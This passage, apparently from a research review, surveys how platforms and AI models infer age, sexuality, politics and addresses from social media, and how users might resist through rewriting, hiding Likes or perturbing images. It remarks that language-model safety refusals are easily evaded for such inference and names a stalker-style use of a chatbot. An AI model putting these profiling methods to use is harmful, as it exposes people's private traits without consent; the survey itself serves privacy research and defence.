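To measure TikTok's errors, West and colleagues showed the phone 44,903 face photos on a screen. The photos came from a public collection labelled by age range, sex and ethnicity. The age estimates were roughly right for people around 40 but far too high for children. The median estimate for children under three was 13, so about half of them were estimated to be old enough for an account. TikTok's chief executive had told the US Congress that the company would compare users' stated ages with the videos they posted. If TikTok used this model for that purpose, it would miss many children. The model was least certain about sex for Black people, and its age estimates for young people were more accurate for Asian faces than for others. Faces on a screen may be harder to analyze than live faces, but that alone would not explain the differences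 between groups.

To test Instagram, West and colleagues generated faces with an AI model and checked most of them by hand. Instagram's eyeglasses score distinguished wearers from non-wearers with an AUC of 0.94 among white men and 0.80 among Asian men. For beards, the AUCs were 0.82 and 0.68. Even after the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, Asian women scored highest on "great wall of china" and white men on "nudity". The generated faces may have had quirks of their own, but Instagram, which has more than two billion users, appears to have the same stereotyping problem as laboratory models.

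West and colleagues did not find out what either company does with the scores. TikTok's privacy policy states that it infers users' age and gender, and Instagram's allows it to use the camera feature to personalise recommendations. Age and sex are usually visible in a face, so these models go beyond what users disclose mainly by analysing images that users may never publish. Both apps have changed many times since the tests.

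### Advertising interests

Some of the inferences Facebook makes for advertising are visible, because advertisers choose audiences by interest and users can look up the interests Facebook has assigned to them. A researcher in Madrid who had never stated his sexual orientation on Facebook received an advert inviting him to connect with the gay community, and then found "Homosexuality" on his list of interests. For *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2018), he and two colleagues set out to count such labels.

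Researchers gathered the interests that Facebook had assigned to 4,577 people who had installed their browser extension. There were 126,192 different interests, with a median of 474 per person. Software picked out the 4,452 whose names or categories were closest in meaning to politics, religion, health, ethnicity and sexuality. Five members of a panel of privacy researchers then judged each one, and a majority classed 2,092 as sensitive. According to Facebook's advertising tool, 73% of users in the European Union had at least one of the 500 most common sensitive interests.

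Most of these labels required little inference. Facebook gave a Like as the reason for 81% of the sensitive labels and a click on an advert for another 16%. Users had added only 0.03% themselves. Recording an interest in a religion after someone likes a page about it is much simpler than predicting sexual orientation from Likes for television series, as the 2013 model did.

The 73% figure also depends on a broad definition, under which an interest in a politician can count as sensitive. In a follow-up, *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?*, González Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021) asked an expert at the Spanish data protection authority to confirm a list of 15 clearly sensitive interests. In February 2019, a third of Facebook users across 197 countries had at least one of them.

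| Interest | Share of Facebook users |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 14.7% |
| Veganism | 10.6% |
| Bible | 9.7% |
| LGBT community | 8.8% |
| Homosexuality | 4.6% |
| Judaism | 3.3% |
| Oncology | 0.8% |
| Any of the 15 | 33.5% |

The audits counted labels but did not check whether they described the person correctly. Many must be wrong if read as statements about the user, because far fewer than 14.7% of people are pregnant at any one time. Such a label records a topic that someone once engaged with.

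A wrong label can still be dangerous. In October 2018 Facebook had assigned "Homosexuality" to 540,000 users in Saudi Arabia, where homosexuality can carry the death penalty, and in November 2020 the figure was still 250,000. Advertisers see the size of an audience but not its members' names. However, González Cabañas and colleagues estimate that an attacker could identify members of such an audience for between €0.015 and €1.50 each by aiming an advert at them and tricking them into revealing who they are.

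The share of EU users with a sensitive interest fell by only about three percentage points between January and October 2018, although the EU's new data protection law took effect in between. Meta (2021), Facebook's parent company, later announced that from 19 January 2022 it would remove targeting options on sensitive topics, such as "Lung cancer awareness", "same-sex marriage" and "Jewish holidays". The privacy group EPIC objected in *Facebook to Limit Ad Targeting for ‘Sensitive’ Characteristics* (2021) that this fell well short of ending adverts based on personal data. Removing a targeting option does not show that the company stopped making the inference behind it. The Markup noted in *Facebook Says It’s Dropped “Sensitive” Ad Targeting Categories* (2022) that Facebook did not make clear how it assigned interests.

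### Political profiling

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for political campaigns, wanted to sell personality predictions. The fullest official account of how it obtained the data for them is *Opinion of the Commission*, a US Federal Trade Commission ruling written by Commissioner Noah Phillips. The company was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so the Commission accepted its staff's allegations as true.

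In 2013 or early 2014, Cambridge Analytica learned of the Cambridge research on predicting personality from Likes. It then made an agreement with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university who already had a Facebook app. In the summer of 2014, the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans, who received a few dollars each for answering a survey and letting the app download their Facebook data. Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate SCL Elections paid the project's costs of more than $500,000. Half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then began displaying a promise that it would not download names or other identifying information, but it still collected their Facebook user IDs.

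Between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data about their friends, which added 50 to 65 million people, or roughly 200 for each participant. It took the friends' names, birth dates, cities and Likes. Kogan trained a model on the participants' survey answers and Likes, then used it to give personality scores to the friends, who had not taken the survey or given consent. He and the company matched the scores with US voter records, at first in 11 states.

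Kogan generally treated a score as reliable if the person had at least ten Likes. That is a low threshold, since ten Likes were only just enough for Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's model to judge people more accurately than a work colleague could.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents from Cambridge Analytica and others involved. It found that the firm had combined the Facebook scores with large amounts of purchased data, by one estimate over 130 billion data points. The firm had built its models mainly from off-the-shelf tools, and its staff worried about their leaders' public claims of influence. According to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*, the regulator considered the models exaggerated and likely inaccurate. The ICO also found that the firm was not involved in the Brexit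 referendum beyond some early enquiries. BNN Bloomberg reported that the firm could not have used the Facebook data in the referendum because the data covered American voters.

No one knows whether the scores changed any votes in the United States. The ICO did not investigate the firm's role in the US election, according to MediaPost's *Big Dada*. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the firm's corporate communications because the UK authorities had seized them. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told the UK Parliament that the Senate committee had never contacted her office for the evidence. The Federal Trade Commission ruled only on whether the company had deceived people. None of these investigations compared voters who received personality-matched messages with similar voters who did not, which would have been necessary to measure an effect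 on votes. The evidence therefore does not show that the firm swung an election or that its scores were worthless.

Governments also draw political inferences from posts. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas. If 1% of the students were supporters and the AI correctly classified 95% of supporters and 95% of non-supporters, about 84% of the students it flagged would not be supporters.

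### Adverts and messages matched to personality

Advertising experiments come closer to the comparison missing from the Cambridge Analytica case. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues ran three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Advertisers could not target people by personality, so the researchers targeted those whose Likes were typical of, for example, extraverts or introverts. They showed each audience some adverts written for its own trait and others written for the opposite trait.

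Matched adverts produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. The largest campaign, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million people, about 390 of whom bought something. If half of them saw a matched advert, the 50% gain amounts to about 80 extra purchases among 1.5 million people. That may be worthwhile for an advertiser, but the adverts left nearly everyone's behaviour unchanged.

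Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the campaigns were not randomised experiments. Facebook's software looks for people in the chosen audience who are likely to respond to a particular advert, so the introverts who saw the "introvert" advert may have differed from the introverts who saw the other one. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. The results give them some support, because each advert tended to do better with its own audience, whereas a simple bias towards one advert would have helped it with both. But the software optimises each combination of advert and audience separately, so it could still have produced some of this pattern. Only random assignment of individual users would rule that out.

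Researchers have since run randomised experiments with AI-written messages. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew facts such as its opponent's age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. How developers trained and instructed the models mattered much more. The second result deserves more weight because the study was much larger and covered hundreds of political issues.

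Participants in both studies supplied the personal facts themselves, and messages matched to inferred traits would work less well. A typical language model puts about 62 people in 100 on the correct side of the median for a personality trait. If a mismatched message loses as much as a matched one gains, the 38 errors cancel 38 of the successes, leaving about a quarter of the benefit of perfect matching. An advertiser could reduce the loss by targeting only people whose predicted scores are extreme.

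### What users foresee

Users mostly expect platforms to learn from what they deliberately provide. In *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) asked 21 American adults how they thought social media companies used AI, and all of them assumed the companies learned from actions such as likes, follows and searches. The researchers then asked whether image analysis took place when a user opened a photo, edited it, applied a face filter or posted it. Ten people chose all four. Of the other eleven, only one chose opening a photo, which is when Instagram's model runs.

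The participants then tried the real TikTok and Instagram models. Several called TikTok's creepy because it ran without any notice, and one man recalled using his phone in the shower. Nineteen found Instagram's labels random. Ten people still preferred TikTok's model, while seven preferred Instagram's, probably because TikTok's produced less data and they could guess how age and sex would be used. The researchers had said they did not know the purpose of either model, so people were accepting a purpose they had guessed.

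Six participants expected to change their behaviour. In a survey two weeks after the last interview, 8 of the 17 who replied said they had, including 4 who had not expected to. One had immediately blocked TikTok's access to her camera and microphone, and others used Instagram less. This suggests that seeing a model at work can affect people more than they predict. However, the study had no comparison group, relied on self-reports, and used volunteers, 19 of whom had a university degree.

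Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Through Their Eyes*, asked 17 Chinese users what AI models could infer from videos on social media. They did not run a model on the participants' own videos, so the answers reflect participants' guesses and past experience with chatbots. Fourteen mentioned location and thirteen mentioned age or sex, while many doubted that a model could judge income or education without an explicit clue such as a payslip. Their intuitions about sex and income fit the tests on Reddit photos, where GPT-4V did far better on sex than on income.

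Eight of the 17 feared that strangers could identify or harass them, and seven feared that companies or criminals would exploit the information. Some also worried about mistakes. One thought a model might infer from a video filmed at Batu Caves, a temple site in Malaysia, that its maker was a local Buddhist.

The largest percentage comes from a survey of 569 people that Li and colleagues ran to justify building their PRISM benchmark. In it, 82.6% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about their public information "being used for privacy inference or profit", and more than 80% thought that platforms did not protect privacy well enough. The first question combines inference with profit, so someone who dislikes targeted advertising but has never heard of attribute inference would count as concerned. Li and colleagues describe the respondents as a diverse cross-section of the online population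 but do not explain how they recruited them, so the percentage may not hold for users in general.

Even a well-designed survey of people's concern could not show whether they know what their accounts reveal or whether they would act on their worry. In the American interviews, all 21 participants wanted more openness about the models, but 15 felt that the models did not really affect them. Researchers could learn more by asking people to predict what a model would infer from their accounts, showing them what it inferred, and recording what they do in the following months.

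## Whether posting less or altering posts prevents inference

People who worry about inference are usually advised to share less, which helps up to a point. In the Reddit profiles that Du and colleagues compiled, the least active users exposed far fewer attributes than the most active ones. But each further Like or post improves accuracy less than the one before, so cutting 300 Likes to 150 probably reduces accuracy only slightly. Other people also keep posting after a user goes quiet, and their posts can reveal things about that user.

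### What contacts give away

In 2009 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles of students and alumni there. They predicted whether a man was gay from the share of his friends who identified as gay men. *Too much information*, a Times Higher Education article (Marcus, 2009), reports that this share was between 3 and 18.3 times as high for gay men as for straight men. FlowingData, a statistics blog, reports that gay men had about seven times as many gay friends on average.

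Jernigan and Mistree's program correctly labelled all the users they privately knew to be gay. This check is valuable because studies of sexual orientation rarely include people who have not declared it. However, it doesn't show how many straight men the program would have mislabelled, since a program that called every man gay would also have passed. Predictions for lesbians and bisexual people were less successful. Other evidence is scarce, since Hinds and Joinson found only seven studies that predicted sexual orientation, two of them from network data.

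Even people who never join a platform can appear in its data, because apps ask new users to share their phone contacts. In 2013 a Facebook bug exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reports that some people then found that Facebook held numbers they had never provided. A file about someone built from other people's data is called a shadow profile.

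In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) tested whether such a profile could include more than contact details. He used an archive of Friendster, a social network that had shut down, to retrace its growth. From data on existing members, he predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of their friends who had not yet joined, then checked the predictions against the profiles those friends later created. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and the two effects multiplied each other.

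Garcia kept the predictors simple, so a platform could probably do better. But all his "outsiders" eventually joined, and people who never join may have different friends. He also did not show that any platform makes such predictions. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014), an earlier study of Friendster that he worked on, states that it offers no evidence that shadow profiles exist.

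Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, repeated the test on a platform that was still running. They predicted where people lived before joining Twitter by taking the most common city among each person's friends who were already on Twitter and used its phone app. The median error was 69 km, compared with 6,309 km for a prediction from randomly chosen users, and the predicted city was correct 32% of the time. Doubling the number of such friends was associated with an error about 29% smaller, though the relationship was loose. An error of 69 km is small enough to identify someone's region but not their address.

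### How much of a user's writing their contacts predict

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) measures how well a Twitter user's next words can be predicted from their contacts' tweets. It uses about 31 million tweets from 927 users and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most.

The calculation starts with the entropy, h, which measures in bits how uncertain the next word is, given earlier text. A typical value was 6.6 bits, which is as uncertain as a random choice among about 97 words. Users had vocabularies of about 5,000 words. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, converts h into Π, the highest share of words that any program could guess correctly:

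h = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

Here N is the size of the vocabulary, and H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a guess is right, which is at most one bit. For h = 6.6 and N = 5,000, Π is about 54%, close to the 53% average that Bagrow and colleagues report for predictions from a user's own earlier tweets.

The tweets of eight or nine contacts gave the same limit as the user's own. Bagrow and colleagues then extrapolated to an unlimited number of accounts:

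| Earlier tweets used | Highest possible share of words guessed |
|---|---|
| Unrelated accounts | 51.2% |
| The user's contacts | 60.8% |
| The user's contacts and the user | 64.0% |

They conclude that contacts alone provide 95% of the achievable accuracy (60.8 / 64.0). But unrelated accounts already give 51.2% accuracy, because everyone uses many of the same words and phrases and discusses the same news. Contacts still provide 75% of the remaining accuracy, which is specific to the user (9.6 of 12.8 points).

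Bagrow and colleagues did not infer anyone's age, politics or other attributes, although their finding is often taken to mean that friends' posts reveal who someone is. They argue that a profile could be built this way in principle. The percentages are also the most that an ideal program could achieve. Contacts who often mentioned the user were more informative, and a user who left the platform would probably be mentioned less, so the contacts' later posts might predict less.

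Cutting ties with friends would not remove every indirect source of information either. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a study of nearly 6,000 Twitter users. In that study, non-friends who visited the same places as a user carried some predictive information, though generally less than friends did.

### Hiding Likes

In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) calculated how many Likes a person would have to hide to escape a prediction. They rebuilt the models of Kosinski and colleagues with data from 164,883 American myPersonality users, and assumed that a company would target the 10% of users with the highest scores for an attribute. For each targeted user, they removed Likes one at a time, starting with the most revealing, until the user's score dropped out of the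 top 10%.

| Prediction | Likes to hide, prediction true | Likes to hide, prediction false |
|---|---|---|
| Gay (men) | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| Muslim | 27.8 | 2.9 |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Uses drugs | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Average of 23 attributes | 9.9 | 5.6 |

On average, targeted users had to hide 7.5 Likes, or 2–3% of their total, to leave the 10% ranked most likely to have the attribute. People whom the model has classified correctly usually have to hide more, because more of their Likes reflect the attribute. Leaving the top 10% also gives limited protection. A man just below the cut-off may still be much more likely to be gay than the average man, and a company could lower its cut-off.

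It could also change its model. With naive Bayes, which treats every Like as independent evidence, the average number of Likes a user had to hide to prevent an inference rose from 7.5 to 50.6. For the inference that a user is female, it rose from 10 to 321. Naive Bayes counts overlapping evidence from Likes several times, which makes it slightly less accurate but makes its inferences much harder to prevent.

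The protection from hiding Likes also fades as users add new ones. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) tested this by removing a random half of each user's Likes, hiding enough of the rest to take the user out of the top 5%, and then gradually restoring the missing half as if it were new activity. Among men the model had identified as male, only 57.6% were still hidden after their Likes had grown by 10%, and 21.5% after their Likes had doubled.

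One user avoided a "Republican" prediction by hiding his Likes of "Conservative" and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A. The prediction returned after he liked pages such as "Sarah Palin". Goethals and colleagues therefore sorted all Likes into 50 groups that tend to occur together, and hid all present and future Likes in the groups that contained the revealing ones. With this method, 86.6% of the men were still hidden after their number of Likes doubled.

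Hiding groups of Likes reduced personalisation by making predictions of users' Big Five traits less accurate, although the drop was fairly small in most cases. The data had no dates, so the simulation assumes that people's tastes do not change. The method also depends on the platform, which would have to identify the revealing Likes and then honour the request not to use them.

Without such help, people are poor at choosing what to hide. Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan (2022), in *Hiding opinions from machine learning*, showed 1,143 American Twitter users words and accounts that strongly indicated to a model whether someone was for or against feminism, Hillary Clinton or atheism. Participants identified the right side 33% of the time for feminism, 39% for Clinton and 50% for atheism. Two of the five possible answers counted as correct, so random guessing would have been right 40% of the time.

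Waniek and colleagues also found that adding false signals, such as having an opponent of feminism follow feminist accounts, could effectively mislead current algorithms. But friends can also see whom a user follows, so these signals may mislead them too.

### Rewriting text

Deleting names and places from posts leaves other cues. A tool that deletes "Boston", for example, may leave in a complaint about working on Patriots' Day, which also suggests the city. From such cues, Lermen and colleagues' agent could still identify most of the Hacker News users it was tested on. Staab and colleagues concluded from their Reddit tests that ordinary text anonymisation was ineffective against language models.

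*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab and colleagues, 2024) later used language models to protect writers. A model infers the writer's attributes and explains which details revealed them. A model then rewrites those details in more general terms, and the process repeats. For example, "Patriots' Day" might become "a public holiday". In tests with 13 models, the method beat commercial anonymisation tools at preventing inference and at keeping the text useful. Participants in a 50-person study also preferred the rewritten texts.

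Removing revealing details from a post should carry over between models better than hiding Likes from one particular model, because no reader can use a detail that is no longer in the text. A stronger model may still pick up cues that the rewriting model missed. Some posts also lose their point, since a recommendation of a local bakery is useless without the bakery's name. Rewriting a post also doesn't change copies that people have already made.

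### Altering images

Researchers have tried altering photos in ways that people barely notice but that disrupt a vision-language model. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, adjusted each photo step by step until a model tended to answer "unknown" to private questions, such as the owner's income, while still answering ordinary questions about the scene. They changed no colour value by more than 6 on a scale from 0 to 255, and tested 522 photos on three older open models.

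| Model | Private questions answered, before and after | Other questions answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77% → 24% | 95% → 91% |
| InstructBLIP | 94% → 14% | 97% → 95% |
| Otter | 93% → 25% | 93% → 89% |

Two existing methods, covering sensitive areas and scrambling the image, still let the models answer 58–70% of the private questions and spoiled more of the ordinary answers. Fan and colleagues' method was less effective on private questions they had not used when altering the photos. InstructBLIP answered 32% of these questions and Otter 36%.

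The figures show only how often models answered. How much their accuracy fell is unknown because the photos came from a public collection with no record of their owners' real attributes.

The more serious weakness is that protection built against one model barely worked against the others. Fan and colleagues saw only a weak effect between BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar designs. A user cannot know which model a stranger will choose, and the stranger can try several. The method is evidence that such protection is possible, but users cannot rely on it yet.

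### Warnings and refusals

Waniek and colleagues found that people do not recognise what reveals their personal attributes, and a warning before posting could help. The program giving the warning would have to check the whole account to catch inferences that combine several posts. If it checked only Ruth's photo of the evening sky, it would have no basis for flagging the water tower.

The closest recent test, *A Multimodal AI Approach for Predicting Personal Privacy Preferences in Photo Sharing* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns other people in a photo. It used a vision-language model to predict whether 486 people would be comfortable with a photo of themselves being shared in each of 16 situations. The model was right 84% of the time. Judging from the paper's other scores, always giving the more common answer would have been right about 74% of the time, and the model found only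 60% of the less common answers. The researchers did not show anyone a warning, so they did not test whether people would post differently if warned. The follow-up survey by West and colleagues suggests that some would.

Refusals by AI models require no effort from users, but Sun and colleagues found that some models refuse far more often than others. The three models that Fan and colleagues tested answered between 77% and 94% of private questions about unaltered photos. Staab and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the safety training of language models did not protect users from inference, and Fan and colleagues also consider such safeguards too easy to evade. Refusals can still deter casual curiosity, particularly when the most convenient models refuse. They have no effect on purpose-built programs that predict attributes from Likes or contacts, which have no refusal mechanism.

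## Ethical objections and legal limits

Users cannot reliably prevent inference on their own, so much depends on whether other people ought to draw such inferences and whether the law stops them. The usual defence has three premises:

1. The material is public.
2. The user chose to post it.
3. Inference only reads the material more carefully than most people would.

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, a philosophy paper, defends the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating a right to privacy. On this view, a stranger who legitimately sees a user's posts and works out her address from them has not violated her right to privacy. Rejecting the principle would mean that some of the conclusions people can hardly help drawing about each other are wrongs in themselves.

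But the principle concerns only privacy. An employer who infers from a photo that an applicant is pregnant and then rejects her has discriminated against her, whether or not the inference invaded her privacy.

### Is the material public?

Some inferences use data that was never public, so the defence that the data was already public does not cover them. Instagram's image model scored photos that users had selected but not uploaded, and Cambridge Analytica's scores came from Likes that an app had collected from its users' friends.

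The best-known argument for protecting the privacy of public posts comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who set out the theory of contextual integrity in 2004. She describes a flow of information by whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or for sale. A flow respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, patients expect to tell their doctor about an illness, but they do not expect the doctor to tell their employer.

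Ruth posts her runs for followers who like running. A company could combine the runs with the station and water tower that appear in her posts, work out her address and sell it to a debt collector. Nobody would have broken into her account, but the recipient, the type of information and the terms would have changed. Her posts being public does not make this flow of information acceptable.

The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 1989 case about criminal records compiled by the FBI. Courthouses around the country already held many of the entries as public records. The Court still ruled that journalists could not obtain a private citizen's compiled file under the freedom of information law, because collecting scattered entries in one place itself affects privacy.

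Contextual integrity is weakest in settings with few settled norms, such as social media. Nissenbaum accepts new flows if they serve the purposes of the setting better than the old ones, which leaves a lot to judgement. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by asking annotators what was appropriate for each photo. They also argue against a blanket ban on locating photos, because it would treat valid and malicious uses alike. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists investigative journalism among the potentially beneficial uses, and covert surveillance and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) among the dangers. A reporter checking where an airstrike happened and a stalker looking for a bedroom window may use the same model. Contextual integrity gives grounds for treating these uses differently, even if the photos are equally public.

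### Did the user choose to reveal it?

Ruth chose to post a photo of an evening sky, but she chose to reveal her address only if she could have foreseen that the water tower in it would give it away. The evidence suggests that people are bad at foreseeing this. Waniek and colleagues found that Twitter users were no better than random guessing at recognising the signals that gave away opinions. Foresight is even harder with old posts, since someone who uploaded a photo in 2014 could not have known what a vision-language model would infer from it.

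Defenders of the Inference Principle can answer that people bear unforeseen consequences all the time. Someone who walks through a town, for example, accepts that a witness may remember them. But that risk is familiar, unlike a hidden statistical link. The philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argued in 2019, contrary to the principle, that people can keep a right to privacy over facts inferred from information they have made public.

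In 2014, Nissenbaum and Solon Barocas raised a more damaging objection to relying on choice. They described a "tyranny of the minority": when a small group agrees to disclose something, it becomes possible to infer the same thing about everyone else. Kosinski and colleagues' model could estimate a man's sexual orientation, even if he had not stated it, because other men had declared theirs. Leaving the platform would not help him if his friends stayed. Longer consent forms would not solve this, because companies often do not yet know what their users' data will reveal.

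### Does inference only read more carefully?

Predicting a trait from Likes goes beyond careful reading, because the model adds a pattern that it learned from other people. A Like for "Curly Fries" gave no indication of intelligence until researchers compared users' Likes with their test scores. Inferring facts is closer to reading, since a legible station sign in a photo names the station.

Inferring attributes from someone's posts often produces false statements about them, which reading the posts usually doesn't. A false label can put someone in as much danger as a true one, and correcting it can require them to give up the privacy they were trying to keep. For example, a person wrongly flagged as ill may have to disclose their medical records to prove they are not.

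As predictions become more accurate, fewer people are misjudged but more have their secrets exposed, so greater accuracy does not remove the ethical objections. Misjudgement is the larger problem for personality, where predictions are weak, while exposure is at least as serious as misjudgement for home addresses.

### The case for inference

The same errors do much less harm when someone uses the prediction to help. Where few patients are depressed, most of the people flagged by the Facebook model for depression would not have it. A doctor who asks each of them how they are feeling takes only a little of their time, while an insurer that raises premiums for everyone on the same list overcharges most of them.

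Since 2017 Facebook has scanned posts outside the EU for signs that someone may be about to attempt suicide, and its reviewers can alert the emergency services. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018) lists inferring imminent suicide attempts as "potentially troubling", along with inferring sexual orientation and race. Both the scanning and the concern about it are reasonable. A timely call could save a life, but people may stop posting about how they feel if they learn that a post may lead to a police visit.

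Research on groups is easier to defend because nobody has to act on a prediction about a particular person, although a model that makes errors on one group's language will still misdescribe that group. Users can also benefit from inferences about themselves, through better recommendations or a program that shows them what a stranger could infer from their account. The provider can then show users the inference and ask whether they want it, and a company that would rather not do so has a weaker claim to be acting for them.

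### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed that the law should regulate inferences themselves. They call inferences "economy class" personal data. Europeans have rights to see, correct and delete data about themselves, but these rights are weaker for inferences, partly because companies can cite trade secrecy to resist them.

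Wachter and Mittelstadt trace the gap to the EU's Court of Justice, which has repeatedly held that data protection law governs the data used in a decision but does not guarantee that the decision is accurate. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, for example, the Court ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that he could not use the right to correct data to change his wrong answers.

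Under their proposal, an organisation that wanted to draw "high-risk inferences" on a large scale would first have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. An employer who wanted to score applicants' personalities from their Facebook posts would have to disclose how weak such predictions are for individuals. The employer would also have to justify using the posts in hiring, and even a perfectly accurate model could fail that requirement. A test of accuracy alone would reward companies for collecting more data.

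It is less clear how far the right would reach, because Wachter and Mittelstadt define high-risk inferences in two ways. In their introduction, these are inferences that either damage privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Later in the article, an inference must meet both conditions. A Facebook advertising label such as "Homosexuality" invades privacy, but an advert is not normally an important decision, so the narrower definition would probably exclude it.

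Wachter and Mittelstadt say their proposed right to reasonable inferences would have to accommodate trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Two later rulings have weakened the objection from trade secrets and narrowed the gap in legal protection. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score already counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people can demand an explanation of how such a decision was made, and that a regulator or court must weigh any disputed trade secrets. Neither ruling requires a company to justify an inference in advance.

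Two other objections are harder to answer. First, "reasonable" has no fixed threshold. The same accuracy may be good enough for choosing an advert and far too low for choosing an employee, so regulators would need to judge the statistics case by case. Second, the right would bind organisations, but EU data protection law exempts purely personal activities. A man who asks a chatbot to locate his former partner's window would probably owe her no justification, although he might be committing an offence under another law.

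### Warning the public or supplying a tool

Wang and Kosinski presented their study on inferring sexual orientation from faces as a warning. They wrote that they had hesitated to publish it, and that they had used only existing methods, which companies and governments could already apply. The American gay rights organisations GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign dismissed the study as junk science and called it dangerous.

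Security researchers usually report a software flaw to its maker first, so that it can be fixed before criminals learn of it. Staab and colleagues did the same, contacting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta before publishing their Reddit tests. No maker can fix what faces or old Likes reveal, so warnings about them mainly help lawmakers and platforms. The research on Likes gave privacy campaigners some of their best evidence, but Cambridge Analytica also set out to copy it.

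Researchers can limit the harm by publishing accuracy figures and withholding the trained model. This offered some protection when building a model required thousands of volunteers, but it offers much less now that anyone can do the equivalent by prompting a language model.

Wang and Kosinski used dating photos without asking the people pictured for consent. The myPersonality volunteers had agreed to donate their data for research, but the project then shared it widely. *New Scientist* reported in May 2018 that more than 280 people at nearly 150 institutions had had access, and that a working username and password had been on the web for about four years. Facebook banned the app that August, saying it had shared information with researchers and companies under only limited protections. The project had removed names, but people may still be identifiable from sentences they wrote.

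Researchers also used the data in ways the volunteers could not have foreseen. In 2023 Peters and Matz gave posts by 1,000 of them to OpenAI's models. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so someone who clicked "agree" in 2010 could not have expected this.

Using invented users avoids most of these problems, but the fictional accounts in SopriBench followed patterns from real accounts whose owners had not volunteered. A public benchmark also helps people build better profiling systems as well as warning tools. To learn how often inferences about real people are right, researchers still need volunteers who report their own attributes.

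### Sensitive data under EU law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), quoted in Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?*, prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent. Age, income, home address and personality are not on the list, but they still count as ordinary personal data.

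In August 2022 the Court of Justice held that the article also covers data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information", a phrase quoted in Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference*. The case, C-184/20, came from Lithuania, where the law required officials' declarations of interests to be published online. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that a declaration included the name of the official's partner, from which a reader could work out the official's sexual orientation.

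Lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling changed the law. Addleshaw Goddard, in *CJEU issue decision on special category data*, calls it more a restatement than a shift but expects it to embolden regulators. Read literally, the ruling could cover most accounts. Ruth's lanyard might mean that she works at the hospital or that she is a patient there, and the Court did not explain how probable a sensitive inference has to be.

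In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's general ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. It also held that a Like falls under the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" only if the user has deliberately chosen settings that open it to an unlimited number of people. In 2024 the Court ruled on a complaint by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned his homosexuality at a public event. It held that his statement did not entitle Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered outside its platform, for personalised advertising.

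### The AI Act's ban on inferring traits from biometric data

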